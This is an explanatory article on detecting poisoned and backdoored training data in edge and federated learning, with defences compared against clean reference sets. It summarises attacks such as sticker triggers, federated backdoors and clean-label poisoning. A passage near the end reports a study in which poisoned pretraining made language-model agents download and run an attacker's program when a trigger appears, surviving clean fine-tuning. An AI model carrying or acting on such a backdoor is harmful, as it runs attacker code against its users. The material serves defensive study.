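# Screening Out Poisoned and Backdoored Data in Edge and Federated Learning: What Comparison with a Clean Model Can and Cannot Catch

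## How poisoned data from devices enter a shared model

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model by adding or altering training data. It is a practical concern when the data come from devices that the model's owner does not control. Google trains the word prediction of its Gboard keyboard on data that stay on users' phones, and Apple uses the same technique for speech recognition in Siri, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues noted in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). Anyone who controls some of the devices can use them to influence the model. A common defence compares what the devices send with something believed to be clean, and rejects whatever differs too much. How well this works depends on what the devices send, who can tamper with it, and what the owner can inspect.

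Suppose a city trains a traffic-sign classifier on images from its roadside cameras. Some of the training images show stop signs with a small yellow sticker and are labeled "speed limit". The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies those with the sticker as speed-limit signs. This hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger.

The camera example is hypothetical, but *BadNets* (2017) carried out this kind of attack on a sign detector trained on a set of 8,612 US road images. The triggers were the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower). The three backdoored networks classified 90.3 to 94.2 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.1 to 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for an honestly trained network. A photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it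 was classified as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. The attacker in that experiment was a dishonest contractor who ran the whole training, whereas an attacker who holds only a few cameras has less control over training.

### Training on an edge server, and training in rounds

Edge learning means training on data from devices near the user, and it can be arranged in several ways. *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, 2023) calls one arrangement centralised: every device uploads its data to a nearby server, which pools the data, trains one model and sends the model back. The city's cameras would upload images and labels, and an image of a stickered stop sign would be one more row in the pooled data. In a peer-to-peer arrangement, devices exchange and combine models without a server, so each device would have to do its own screening.

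Federated learning leaves the images on the cameras. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for data that are too private or too bulky to collect. Training proceeds in rounds of three steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of devices and sends each one the current global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$.
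2. Each chosen device $k$ trains that model for a few passes over its own data, arrives at new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, and sends back the change, $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. This change is its update.
3. The server averages the updates, giving each device a weight in proportion to its number of training examples, and adds the result to the global model.

In symbols, with $n_k$ examples on device $k$ and $n$ on all the devices in the round together:

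$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives both forms, which are equal because the weights add up to one.

If 50 cameras take part with equally many images, the formula gives each update a weight of 1/50, so the 49 honest updates dilute the poisoned one. An attacker can overcome this dilution with a large image count $n_k$ or a large update $\Delta_k$. A camera with a hundred times as many images as each of the others would carry 100/149 of the weight, about two thirds. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the amount of data per device was by itself a highly effective defence against poisoned data, at least for attacks on overall accuracy. Making $\Delta_k$ large requires control of the device's software.

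### What the attacker controls

An attacker with stickers and no computer skills controls only what a camera senses. The camera photographs the altered sign, and the city's own labelling process supplies the label. If that process works, a stickered stop sign enters the training set as "stop", which teaches the model to ignore the sticker. The model would learn to associate the sticker with "speed limit" only from images that carry that label, and this attacker cannot write labels. The attacker also cannot control how the sticker looks once photographed. *Narcissus* (2022) lists the obstacles to a physical trigger: the sensor shifts colours and loses pixels, and viewing angle, rotation and background vary.

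An attacker who can edit a device's stored data chooses both image and label. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) assumed such an attacker, who adds a small number of mislabelled photographs of people wearing a trigger object and has no other control over training. In federated learning, the camera's software then computes its update correctly from the poisoned data, which limits what the update can be. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the limit with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of data can produce a gradient of 17, whereas an attacker who writes the update directly can submit any number.

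*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who controls the device itself. This attacker can choose the local data, change the training procedure, alter the resulting parameters before sending them, and adapt all of this from round to round, but cannot control the averaging rule or the other participants' training. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 such attackers brought the backdoor to 50 per cent accuracy, while attackers who could only poison data needed 400 to reach the same level.

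Breaking into devices is expensive, though, so an attacker who manipulates updates directly will usually control fewer devices than one who only poisons data. Much of the research assumes that at least a quarter of devices are hostile. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 0.1 per cent of devices for attackers who poison data and 0.01 per cent for those who break in. At these levels, with no defence beyond plain averaging, accuracy on a handwriting task fell from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent under data poisoning and to 73.4 per cent under direct manipulation of updates, a drop five times as large with a tenth as many devices.

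Those ceilings apply better to phones than to cameras. In a city with 500 cameras, a single compromised camera is 0.2 per cent of the total, which exceeds the 0.1 per cent ceiling. The accuracy figures also come from attacks on general accuracy and don't cover backdoors.

Several devices can work together, and one much-studied design gives each a fragment of the trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, asked whether this design is effective because it splits the trigger or because it uses more attackers. They ran 875 federated trainings, including a control, omitted from earlier work, in which the same attackers each had the complete trigger. Adding attackers raised the share of successful attacks in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among an unchanged number of attackers changed that share by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when they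 tuned both versions equally. The number of poisoned updates that reach the average is therefore a better guide to the threat than whether the trigger is split.

### What the poison is for

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three aims of poisoning attacks. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify particular, unaltered inputs, such as the stop sign at one junction. A backdoor affects any input that carries the trigger. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) instead treats "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as synonyms. It also notes that the aims can overlap, since a backdoor whose trigger happens to occur in every test image is in effect an attack on overall accuracy.

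Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, which respond to a feature already present in the scene, such as a racing stripe on a car, rather than one the attacker adds. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after training, because other people's striped cars activate the backdoor.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a moderate loss of overall accuracy goes unnoticed. Suppose the city's classifier could have reached 85 per cent, but poisoned data hold it at 80. The city has no 85 per cent model to compare it with, so 80 per cent looks like the best the data allow.

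For a screen that examines samples, it matters more whether the label is wrong. The stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong-label poison, and a person who looked at it would see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps its correct label, so checking labels against images would reveal no error. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) did this with traffic signs. The attack added a faint wave pattern to training images of the target class, in one case signs for a speed limit of 50, and left their labels alone. The trained network then classified signs of several other classes as "speed limit 50" when they carried the pattern, while its accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 95 per cent for every class.

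### Three places to inspect

On an edge server that receives uploads, the city can examine each image and its label, and usually knows which camera the image came from. It can discard a single image and keep the rest. However, it cannot yet tell whether an odd image will affect the model, because that depends on the other images and on the training, and a clean-label poisoned image may not look odd at all. Federated learning prevents this inspection by design, because the images never leave the cameras.

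The server can instead examine individual updates as they arrive. Each update shows the combined effect of one camera's data, and the server knows which camera sent it, so it can reject the update or give it less weight. However, the server cannot see the data themselves. A camera with 5 stickered images among 500 sends a single vector, perhaps of millions of numbers, that combines the effects of all 500 images. The server also cannot tell whether the camera computed that vector from any data at all.

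The last place to look for an attack is the global model after averaging, which the owner always has. It contains the effect of any attack but no record of who contributed what. *BadNets* shows that the obvious test, accuracy on clean images, can reveal little. The network with the bomb trigger lost 2.9 points of average accuracy. Checking each class separately would have revealed more, since accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. With the flower trigger, however, average accuracy rose slightly and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by only 3.6 points.

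*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Patel, 2020) reports a test closer to daily operation. The security company F-Secure had 247 real computers jointly train a detector for suspicious program launches, with one of them under an attacker's control. In one run, the attacker added 9,047 invented events, 0.04 per cent of a total of about 22.5 million. This made the launch the attacker wanted to hide look markedly less suspicious, and the change in the model could have passed for ordinary day-to-day drift. A larger attack used 345,466 events and distorted part of the score distribution thirtyfold, which routine monitoring of the model would have caught. Inspecting the global model therefore limits how large an attack can be without being noticed.

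### Why secure aggregation hides the updates

Data kept on a device are not entirely private, because the updates it sends can reveal information about them. Wei and colleagues describe how an observer can reconstruct training images from a device's gradients. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives a simpler example, a word predictor in which some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word. The non-zero entries of an update therefore show which words the user has typed recently. Because the server needs only the sum of the updates, the paper's protocol reveals only that sum to it.

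Every pair of devices agrees on a random mask, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three cameras have the values 3, 5 and 4 for a single parameter, and arithmetic wraps around to zero at 100. Cameras A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 25. Camera A sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60. Camera B sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10, which wraps to 90, and camera C sends 4 − 17 − 25 = −38, which wraps to 62. The server adds 60, 90 and 62 to get 212, which wraps to 12, the true total. Each number the server receives is, by itself, indistinguishable from a random one. The full protocol includes extra steps so that it still works if up to a third of the devices drop out partway through.

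Because the updates are masked, the server cannot measure the size or direction of camera B's update, and if the sum looks wrong, it cannot trace the fault to a camera. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that masking makes it impossible to screen incoming models, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that it makes their attack easier. The conflict between privacy and screening persists. *DisAgg* (2026) calls protecting individual contributions a central design requirement for practical federated learning, while *CQSA* (2026) lists the server's inability to see individual updates among the obstacles to detecting malicious devices.

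A server that cannot see individual updates may still see totals for groups of devices. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a Google system in which secure aggregation is optional. The computation it requires of the server grows with the square of the number of devices, which in practice limits one aggregation to some hundreds. The system therefore masks updates within groups of at least $k$ devices and adds up the group totals without masking. A server could compare those totals with one another, but a poisoned update would be mixed with at least $k-1$ others, and rejecting its group would discard them all.

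### Honest devices that disagree

Even when the server can see every update, a difference between updates is weak evidence of an attack. A camera on a motorway photographs many speed-limit signs and hardly any stop signs, while the reverse is true of a camera in a residential street. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every device in effect draws from the same pool. The cameras' data are non-IID, so their honest updates change the shared model in different ways. McMahan and colleagues counted non-IID data among the defining features of federated learning. The amount of data also varies between devices. In F-Secure's test, the average computer reported 91,007 events, but one honest computer reported 5,610,402, a quarter of the total.

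Experimenters usually have a single public dataset and must create the disagreement artificially. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, do it with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions. For each device they draw a mix of classes

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ is the mix in the population as a whole and $\alpha$ sets how closely devices follow it. With a very large $\alpha$ every camera has the same mix of signs. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each camera has signs of one class only. They divided 50,000 images among 100 simulated devices in this way. With five devices per round and one local pass over the data, accuracy fell to around 35 per cent as the mixes became more extreme, against 86.0 per cent for training in one place. No attacker was involved. The method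 is still common practice: *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and describes that as severe.

A low $\alpha$ makes the test of a screen harder, but it covers only one kind of difference between devices' data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in labels, features and quantity. Hsu and colleagues gave every device 500 images from the same collection, so only the mix of labels varied. Such a test leaves out differences in features, such as those caused by a dirty lens or a camera that faces the evening sun.

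Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also hold that non-IID data make poisoning worse, since an attacker can exploit updates that are already skewed. The mechanism is plausible, but one experiment that appears to support it is weaker evidence than its main result suggests. In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*, Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier of network attacks with 3 honest and 7 malicious devices. They report that poisoning cut accuracy to 85.98 per cent with IID data and to 30.04 per cent with non-IID data. Both figures come from the tenth and last round. One round earlier, the IID model had an accuracy of 7.55 per cent and the non-IID model 93.99 per cent. Accuracy fluctuated so much in both settings that which one looks worse depends on when training stops. The share of malicious devices was also far higher than in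 any realistic deployment.

### Four measures

Two of the usual measures describe the trained model and two describe the screen.

| Measure | Definition | For the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of the attacker's target inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output | Stickered stop signs classified as "speed limit" |
| Clean accuracy | Share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly | Signs without stickers classified correctly |
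| Detection rate | Share of poisoned samples, devices or models that the screen flags | Poisoned images, or compromised cameras, flagged |
| False positive rate | Share of clean samples, devices or models that the screen wrongly flags | Honest images, or honest cameras, flagged |

Lian and colleagues compute the attack success rate on triggered inputs from outside the target class. If the target class is "speed limit", this excludes speed-limit signs with stickers, because that label is correct for them. Some errors on the remaining inputs are unrelated to a backdoor. In *BadNets*, the honestly trained network classified 90.0 per cent of ordinary signs correctly and 82.0 per cent of signs with the yellow square, so an attack success rate is most informative when compared with a clean model's error rate on the same images. Testing with the full trigger alone would miss most of the inputs that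 activate a backdoor trained on fragments of that trigger. When Lian and colleagues trained models on fragments, the best single fragment's success rate was a median of 86 per cent of the full trigger's, against 19 per cent in models trained on the whole trigger.

A good detection rate does not guarantee a low attack success rate. Suppose a fifth of the training images are poisoned, and the screen removes half of them but no clean images. About 11 per cent of the remaining images are poisoned, and in the digit-recognition experiments in *BadNets*, 10 per cent was enough for the attack to succeed.

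### Comparison with a clean reference

Inspection at any of these places needs a definition of "normal", which a clean reference supplies. The city might photograph and label a few hundred signs itself and keep them separate as a trusted set. It can train a small model on them and check whether the model's prediction matches the label on each uploaded image. In federated learning, it can compute its own update from the trusted set and measure how far each camera's update differs from it, or it can compare the new global model with an earlier one that it has reason to trust. In each case, the screen turns the difference into a score and rejects whatever scores above a threshold.

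The method assumes that poisoned data differ from clean data in a way that comparison with the clean model can reveal. This probably holds for the stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit", because a clean model will usually classify the image as a stop sign, which contradicts the label. But a speed-limit sign with the same sticker and its correct label may be just as useful to the attacker, and in that case the clean model and the label agree. No threshold can separate poisoned data from clean data that receive the same scores.

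## Obtaining a clean reference and keeping it clean

The screen can be no better than its reference. The city in the running example can get a reference in five ways. It can photograph and label signs itself, have experts check some of the uploaded images, use an algorithm to pick out a clean subset of the uploads, download a pretrained model, or keep a copy of its own model from before the suspected attack.

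The city's own photographs offer the strongest assurance, because the city knows who took them and does not have to judge from an image's appearance whether someone tampered with it. But collecting them is expensive, and some operators cannot collect such data. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where collecting clean data would mean monitoring both the filming and the upload. An old copy of the model costs nothing and reflects the right roads and cameras, but it is clean only if the attack began after the city saved it. The remaining options save the labour of collection but require the city to trust an inspector, an algorithm or an outside supplier.

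### How many trusted examples

Published defences differ by a factor of a hundred in how much trusted data they need. The table below combines the requirements that *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists for several defences with figures from two other papers. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested a clean-label attack against several defences, and *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector. For comparison, the table converts each figure into a share of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

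| Defence | Purpose | Trusted examples | Share of CIFAR-10 | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | Find poisoned images | 100 | 0.2% | Han and colleagues |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 100 | 0.2% | Han and colleagues |
| FREAK | Find poisoned images | 160 | 0.3% | *Checkerboard* |
| Beatrix, SCR | Find poisoned images | 30 per class | 0.6% | Yang and colleagues |
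| MNTD | Find backdoored models | 1,000 | 2% | Han and colleagues |
| Neural Cleanse, I-BAU | Remove a backdoor from a model | 1,000 | 2% | Han and colleagues |
| PoisonSpot | Find clean-label poison | 5% of the data | 5% | *Checkerboard* |
| De-Pois | Find poisoned samples | 20% of the data | 20% | Han and colleagues |

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) states that defences based on clean data typically need clean data amounting to 5 to 10 per cent of the dataset. Federated defences such as FLTrust can also need trusted data.

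*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) needs the most trusted data because it learns what clean data look like from the trusted examples alone. It trains a generator on those examples to produce more like them, trains a "mimic model" on the enlarged set, and flags any sample that the mimic model scores too low. When the researchers reduced the trusted share from 5 to 0.5 per cent on three tasks, detection accuracy fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.7, and so did F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of poison found. Their detailed results for a 5 per cent share average 0.90 for F1 but only 0.83 for accuracy, so accuracy probably fell by less than the round figures suggest. Half the samples are poisoned in the test sets whose make-up they describe, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

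On CIFAR-10, 0.5 per cent is 250 images. With 300 trusted images, Yang and colleagues found over 99.5 per cent of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged under 2 per cent of clean ones. The attacks differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a plausible reason for the gap is that SCR takes its description of images from a classifier trained on the whole untrusted pool. It uses the trusted images only for comparison, so it has much less to learn from them. Even with 2,500 clean images, however, PoisonSpot could not separate the 20 poisoned images in *Checkerboard* from the clean ones.

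### Poison in the trusted set

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested five defences, first with a clean trusted set and then with a poisoned one.

| Defence | Poisoned examples | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | 1 of 100 | Share of poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% (guessing) |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Chance of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% (guessing) |
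| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% (no defence) |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% (no defence) |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy of the trained model | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% (no defence) |

One poisoned image in 100 made the frequency-based detector far worse than guessing. Zeng and colleagues write in their abstract that the defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1 per cent poison, and Han and colleagues repeat this claim for all five defences. The measurements strictly support it only for I-BAU, which failed at 0.8 per cent. The frequency-based detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1 per cent and Neural Cleanse at 3 per cent, while MW-Net still did better than no defence at 20 per cent. Zeng and colleagues report only one level of contamination for each defence, so their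 results do not show the level at which each begins to fail.

How much contamination a defence tolerates depends on how it uses the trusted set. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both add a reconstructed trigger to some of the trusted images and retrain the model to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues think a few poisoned images can outweigh the benefit of I-BAU because it adds the trigger to fewer images. De-Pois is more tolerant. Chen and colleagues found that its accuracy and F1 fell by about 10 per cent once the trusted set contained any poison, then changed little until the poisoned share passed 20 per cent.

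### Checking images by eye

Zeng and colleagues tested whether expert inspection can keep out poisoned data, using 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10 per cent of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three annotators. The annotators saw every image with its label and judged whether it was clean and matched the label.

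The annotators missed 8.33 per cent of the poisoned images when the attack had changed only labels, 10.8 per cent when it had changed both images and labels, and over 86 per cent when it had changed only the images, as clean-label attacks do. They also rejected 9.13 per cent of the clean images.

At these rates, inspection would reduce the poisoned share of accepted images from 10 per cent to about 1.3 per cent for attacks that change both image and label, but only to about 9.5 per cent for attacks that change the image alone. Even 1.3 per cent is more than was needed to defeat the frequency-based detector, MNTD and I-BAU. People may do better with images larger than CIFAR-10's, which are only 32 pixels square, but Zeng and colleagues leave that question open.

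Inspection is therefore a good way for the city to catch wrong labels, but it is poor at catching altered pixels. It is also laborious, and Han and colleagues point out that the work grows in proportion to the number of images. Their own method also uses the images that experts confirm as poisoned.

### Sifting a clean subset from the uploads

Algorithms can choose a clean subset, but simple ones do badly. Zeng and colleagues tried five, one of which reconstructs a typical image of each class from the poisoned model and selects the images closest to it. They tested this algorithm on the clean-label attack from *Narcissus*, which had poisoned a tenth of one class. All 100 images it selected from that class were poisoned.

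Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a model trained on clean data predicts poisoned data badly. It therefore looks for the split of the data at which a model trained on one part makes the largest errors on the other:

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_i (1-v_i)\,L(\theta^*(v), z_i), \qquad \theta^*(v)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i v_i\,L(\theta, z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is a training example with its label, $L$ is the loss (a measure of prediction error), and $\theta^*(v)$ is the model that results from training with weights $v$. A weight $v_i$ of 1 puts an example in the training part and a weight of 0 puts it in the test part. Nobody could try every split, so the algorithm allows weights in between and works as follows:

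1. Train a classifier for one pass over all the data, with every weight at 1.
2. Go through the data again in batches. A small second network turns each example's loss into a weight. Make a trial update of the classifier with these weights, adjust the second network to increase the loss on the low-weight examples, and then update the classifier with the new weights.
3. Repeat both steps with different random seeds, to get several pairs of networks.
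4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur every image at random, have each pair assign weights to the altered copies, and average the results.
5. Keep the same number of top-weighted images from each class.

The method relies on poisoned images being a minority in every class. On CIFAR-10, it selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of the 12 attacks tested. Across datasets, selections of up to about 5 per cent of the data contained no poisoned images. The frequency-based detector found 88.54 per cent of *BadNets* images when it used a set selected this way, compared with 89.27 per cent when it used a set known to be clean. Zeng and colleagues also tried two ways of altering poisoned images to give them high weights, but the method selected none of them.

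Later tests of Meta-Sift have been less favourable. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied users who take a ready-made image encoder (the part of a network that turns an image into features) and train only the last layers, as a device with little memory might. In one test on German traffic signs, a quarter of the target class carried a faint blended trigger. Of the 30 images Meta-Sift selected from that class, 16 were poisoned, about twice as many as random choice would give. The paper's own sifter keeps images that stay in the largest cluster of their class and have the same nearest neighbours at every layer of the network. Its selection was entirely clean in 212 of 225 cases. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift to find the poison itself, a harder task than the one it was designed for, and it found at most 21 per cent.

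Each sifter also assumes something about how poison behaves. Meta-Sift favours images whose weights stay high under random changes. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose method also needs no trusted data, starts from nearly the opposite finding, that poisoned images withstand perturbation better than clean ones. Both can be right, because Pu and colleagues use perturbations computed to mislead the model, but neither is reliable against an untested attack. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) filters with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, so the defender has to trust CLIP's own training data instead.

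If the city does sift, it should take only as many images as it needs. In *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), fewer than five poisoned images in a large sifted training subset noticeably raised the attack success rate.

### Coverage

A clean trusted set can still have gaps. Suppose the city took all its photographs by day. Its reference is then unreliable for night images, so poisoned ones may pass unnoticed while clean ones look suspicious. If the threshold rejects 1 per cent of clean daytime images and nearly all clean night images, and a tenth of clean uploads were taken at night, the overall false positive rate is almost 11 per cent. The city could loosen the threshold to keep its night images, but that would also admit more poison.

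Chen and colleagues saw part of this effect with De-Pois, whose detection worsened as they reduced the number of CIFAR-10 classes in its trusted images from ten to five. Han and colleagues found that their method depended more on how clean examples were spread across classes than on how many there were.

Yang and colleagues' method, SCR, reconstructs each image's features as a mixture of trusted images from the same class and examines the remainder. Since a large remainder may only mean that the trusted set lacks similar images, SCR looks for a remainder that many images share. This should help with isolated unusual images, but images from a camera model missing from the trusted set could also share a remainder.

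Random sampling tends to miss rare conditions. If a condition accounts for a share $p$ of the data, the probability that a random trusted set of $n$ images contains no example of it is $(1-p)^n$. For a camera model that supplies 1 per cent of the images, that probability is 37 per cent with 100 trusted images and 5 per cent with 300. Even with 300, the city could expect only three images from that model. It would do better to set quotas for sign type, camera model, location, light and season.

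Sifted subsets are especially prone to gaps because typical images are the easiest to confirm as clean. Zhang and colleagues' sifter is designed to select from the core of each class, so it leaves out the unusual clean images that a screen is most likely to reject by mistake.

### Pretrained models that already carry a backdoor

A pretrained model has usually learned from far more varied data than the city could collect, but the city rarely knows what that data contained. Zhang and colleagues took encoders with backdoors and trained only the last layers, on clean data for a new task. Two attacks that modify the encoder directly still had success rates between 80 and nearly 100 per cent across 12 combinations of datasets. One resulting traffic-sign classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.77 per cent and an attack success rate of 99.63 per cent. Three other attacks, which poison the encoder's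 training data, had success rates of 7 to 58 per cent.

Such a model can still be useful as a reference if the poison in the uploads has a different trigger, because the model's own backdoor then stays inactive. If the same attacker planted both the backdoor and the poison, the reference predicts the attacker's label for a triggered image, and the image passes the screen. Zhang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to below 4 per cent in all their tests by retraining the least trustworthy parts of the encoder, but they needed a clean subset equal to 20 per cent of the new task's data to find those parts.

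Clean training can fail to remove a backdoor even when it changes the whole model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run computer commands, using only clean data for fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a file path contained a certain company's name.

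The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0 per cent of triggered prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. The success rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the final figure was 10.5 per cent. Smaller models were less susceptible. When the trigger was the company name, the figure was 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion. Edge devices often run small models, but this result for language models may not apply to image classifiers.

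Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one, and prompts without the trigger almost never produced the command. A pretrained reference can therefore still contain a backdoor after passing every routine test and undergoing further training on trusted data.

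### Custody, refresh and drift

These findings suggest some working rules for the city:

- Photograph the core of the trusted set with equipment that has never been connected to the camera network, and have two people label each image independently.
- Record who took each image, where, when and with which camera. Keep the files where neither the cameras nor the training server can change them.
- Never add an uploaded image to the trusted set just because the screen accepted it. The accepted images include whatever poison the screen missed.
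- Divide the trusted set by origin and rerun the screen with each part left out in turn. If the results change sharply without one part, find out whether it contains poison or is the only part that covers some condition.
- Check a pretrained reference against a small model trained only on the city's own photographs, and examine the images on which they disagree.
- Photograph new sign types and test new camera models before accepting uploads that involve them. Add these images to the old set, since last winter's photographs will be useful again next winter.

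Honest data also change in unplanned ways. A screen that uses a reference made in summer may reject the first images of snow-covered signs. If rejections rise at every camera at once, the weather or a software update is a likely cause, whereas a rise at only a few cameras suggests a fault or an attack. In either case, the city can send someone to take new photographs at the affected sites.

Using an old copy of the model as the reference raises a similar problem. Suppose the city accepts each day's model if it differs from the previous day's by less than 5 units, then uses it as the next reference. An attack that moves the model by 1 unit a day will never exceed the limit, but after a month it will have moved the model by 30 units. F-Secure's smaller attack, which could have passed for ordinary daily drift, shows that changes of this size can matter. Comparison with a fixed copy would catch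 the slow attack on the fifth day, but honest drift would eventually exceed the limit too, and the city would have to choose a newer copy. That copy might contain a backdoor, so the city should keep the older ones for comparison.

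## Screening raw samples against a clean model

An edge server that receives the images themselves can test each one with two models. The city trains one model on its trusted set and another of the same design on the uploads, then compares how well they predict each upload's label. For an image $x$ with the stated label $y$, a simple score is

$$s(x,y) = L_{\text{clean}}(x,y) - L_{\text{untrusted}}(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{untrusted}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x)}$$

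Here the loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that a model gives the stated label. A high score means that the uploads support a label for which the trusted images provide little support. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the clean model on most of the trusted set and hold back the rest.
2. Divide the uploads into several parts. Score each part with a model trained on the others, because a large network can memorise the label of any image it trains on.
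3. Compute the score of every upload.
4. Score the trusted images held back in step 1, and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.
5. Remove the uploads above the threshold and train the final model on what remains.

Three invented cases show how the score behaves.

| Image | Probability of stated label, clean model | Probability of stated label, untrusted model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
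| Rare sign, correctly labelled | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Clean-label poison | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Subtracting the untrusted model's loss keeps the score low for images whose labels neither model can predict. If someone mislabels a single image by accident, the clean model might give its label a probability of 0.01 and the untrusted model 0.02. The score is then only 0.7, even though the clean model's loss is as high as it was for the stickered sign.

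A threshold of 3 would remove the stickered sign and keep the rare one, but this separation could easily disappear. Suppose the trusted set contains no examples of the rare sign, so the clean model gives its label a probability of 0.01, while the uploads contain enough examples to raise the untrusted model's probability to 0.95. The rare sign then scores 4.6, the same as the poison, and no threshold can separate them. The score measures how much the uploads add to the trusted set, so it can also be high for the useful new examples that the city collects uploads to get. Adding a few photographs of the rare sign to the trusted set would lower its score.

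The clean-label image is out of reach, since a threshold below 0.02 would reject a large share of the honest images too.

A small trusted set is also a problem, because a model trained on a few hundred images gives low probabilities to many ordinary signs, which inflates their scores. Most published methods therefore use the trusted set differently.

### Removing data and measuring the change

Researchers judged training data by its effect on a model long before they studied backdoors. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson and colleagues introduced for spam filters, trains a model with and without a candidate example and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy on a trusted set. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues had sites share their models of abnormal network traffic, so that one site could recognise an attack that was too common in its own data to stand out.

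A single example hardly changes a model, but all the data from one device may change it noticeably. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues therefore test each device's data as a block in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. They group the data using provenance, a record of where each data point came from, which a device can sign so that no other device can forge it. The server trains one model with a device's data and one without it, and removes the data if the model trained without it is more accurate on the trusted set.

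To learn how much change is typical, the server first runs the same test on blocks of trusted data. Baracaldo and colleagues ran 20 such trials and flagged a device when the change exceeded the mean by more than one standard deviation. If the changes follow a normal distribution, that threshold flags about 16 per cent of honest devices, or 80 of the city's 500 cameras. They note that users can adjust the threshold.

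In a simulation with ten honest and two compromised devices, the method began to help at about 100 trusted data points and filtered almost perfectly at 380. With 300 trusted points, it still improved the model when seven of ten devices were compromised.

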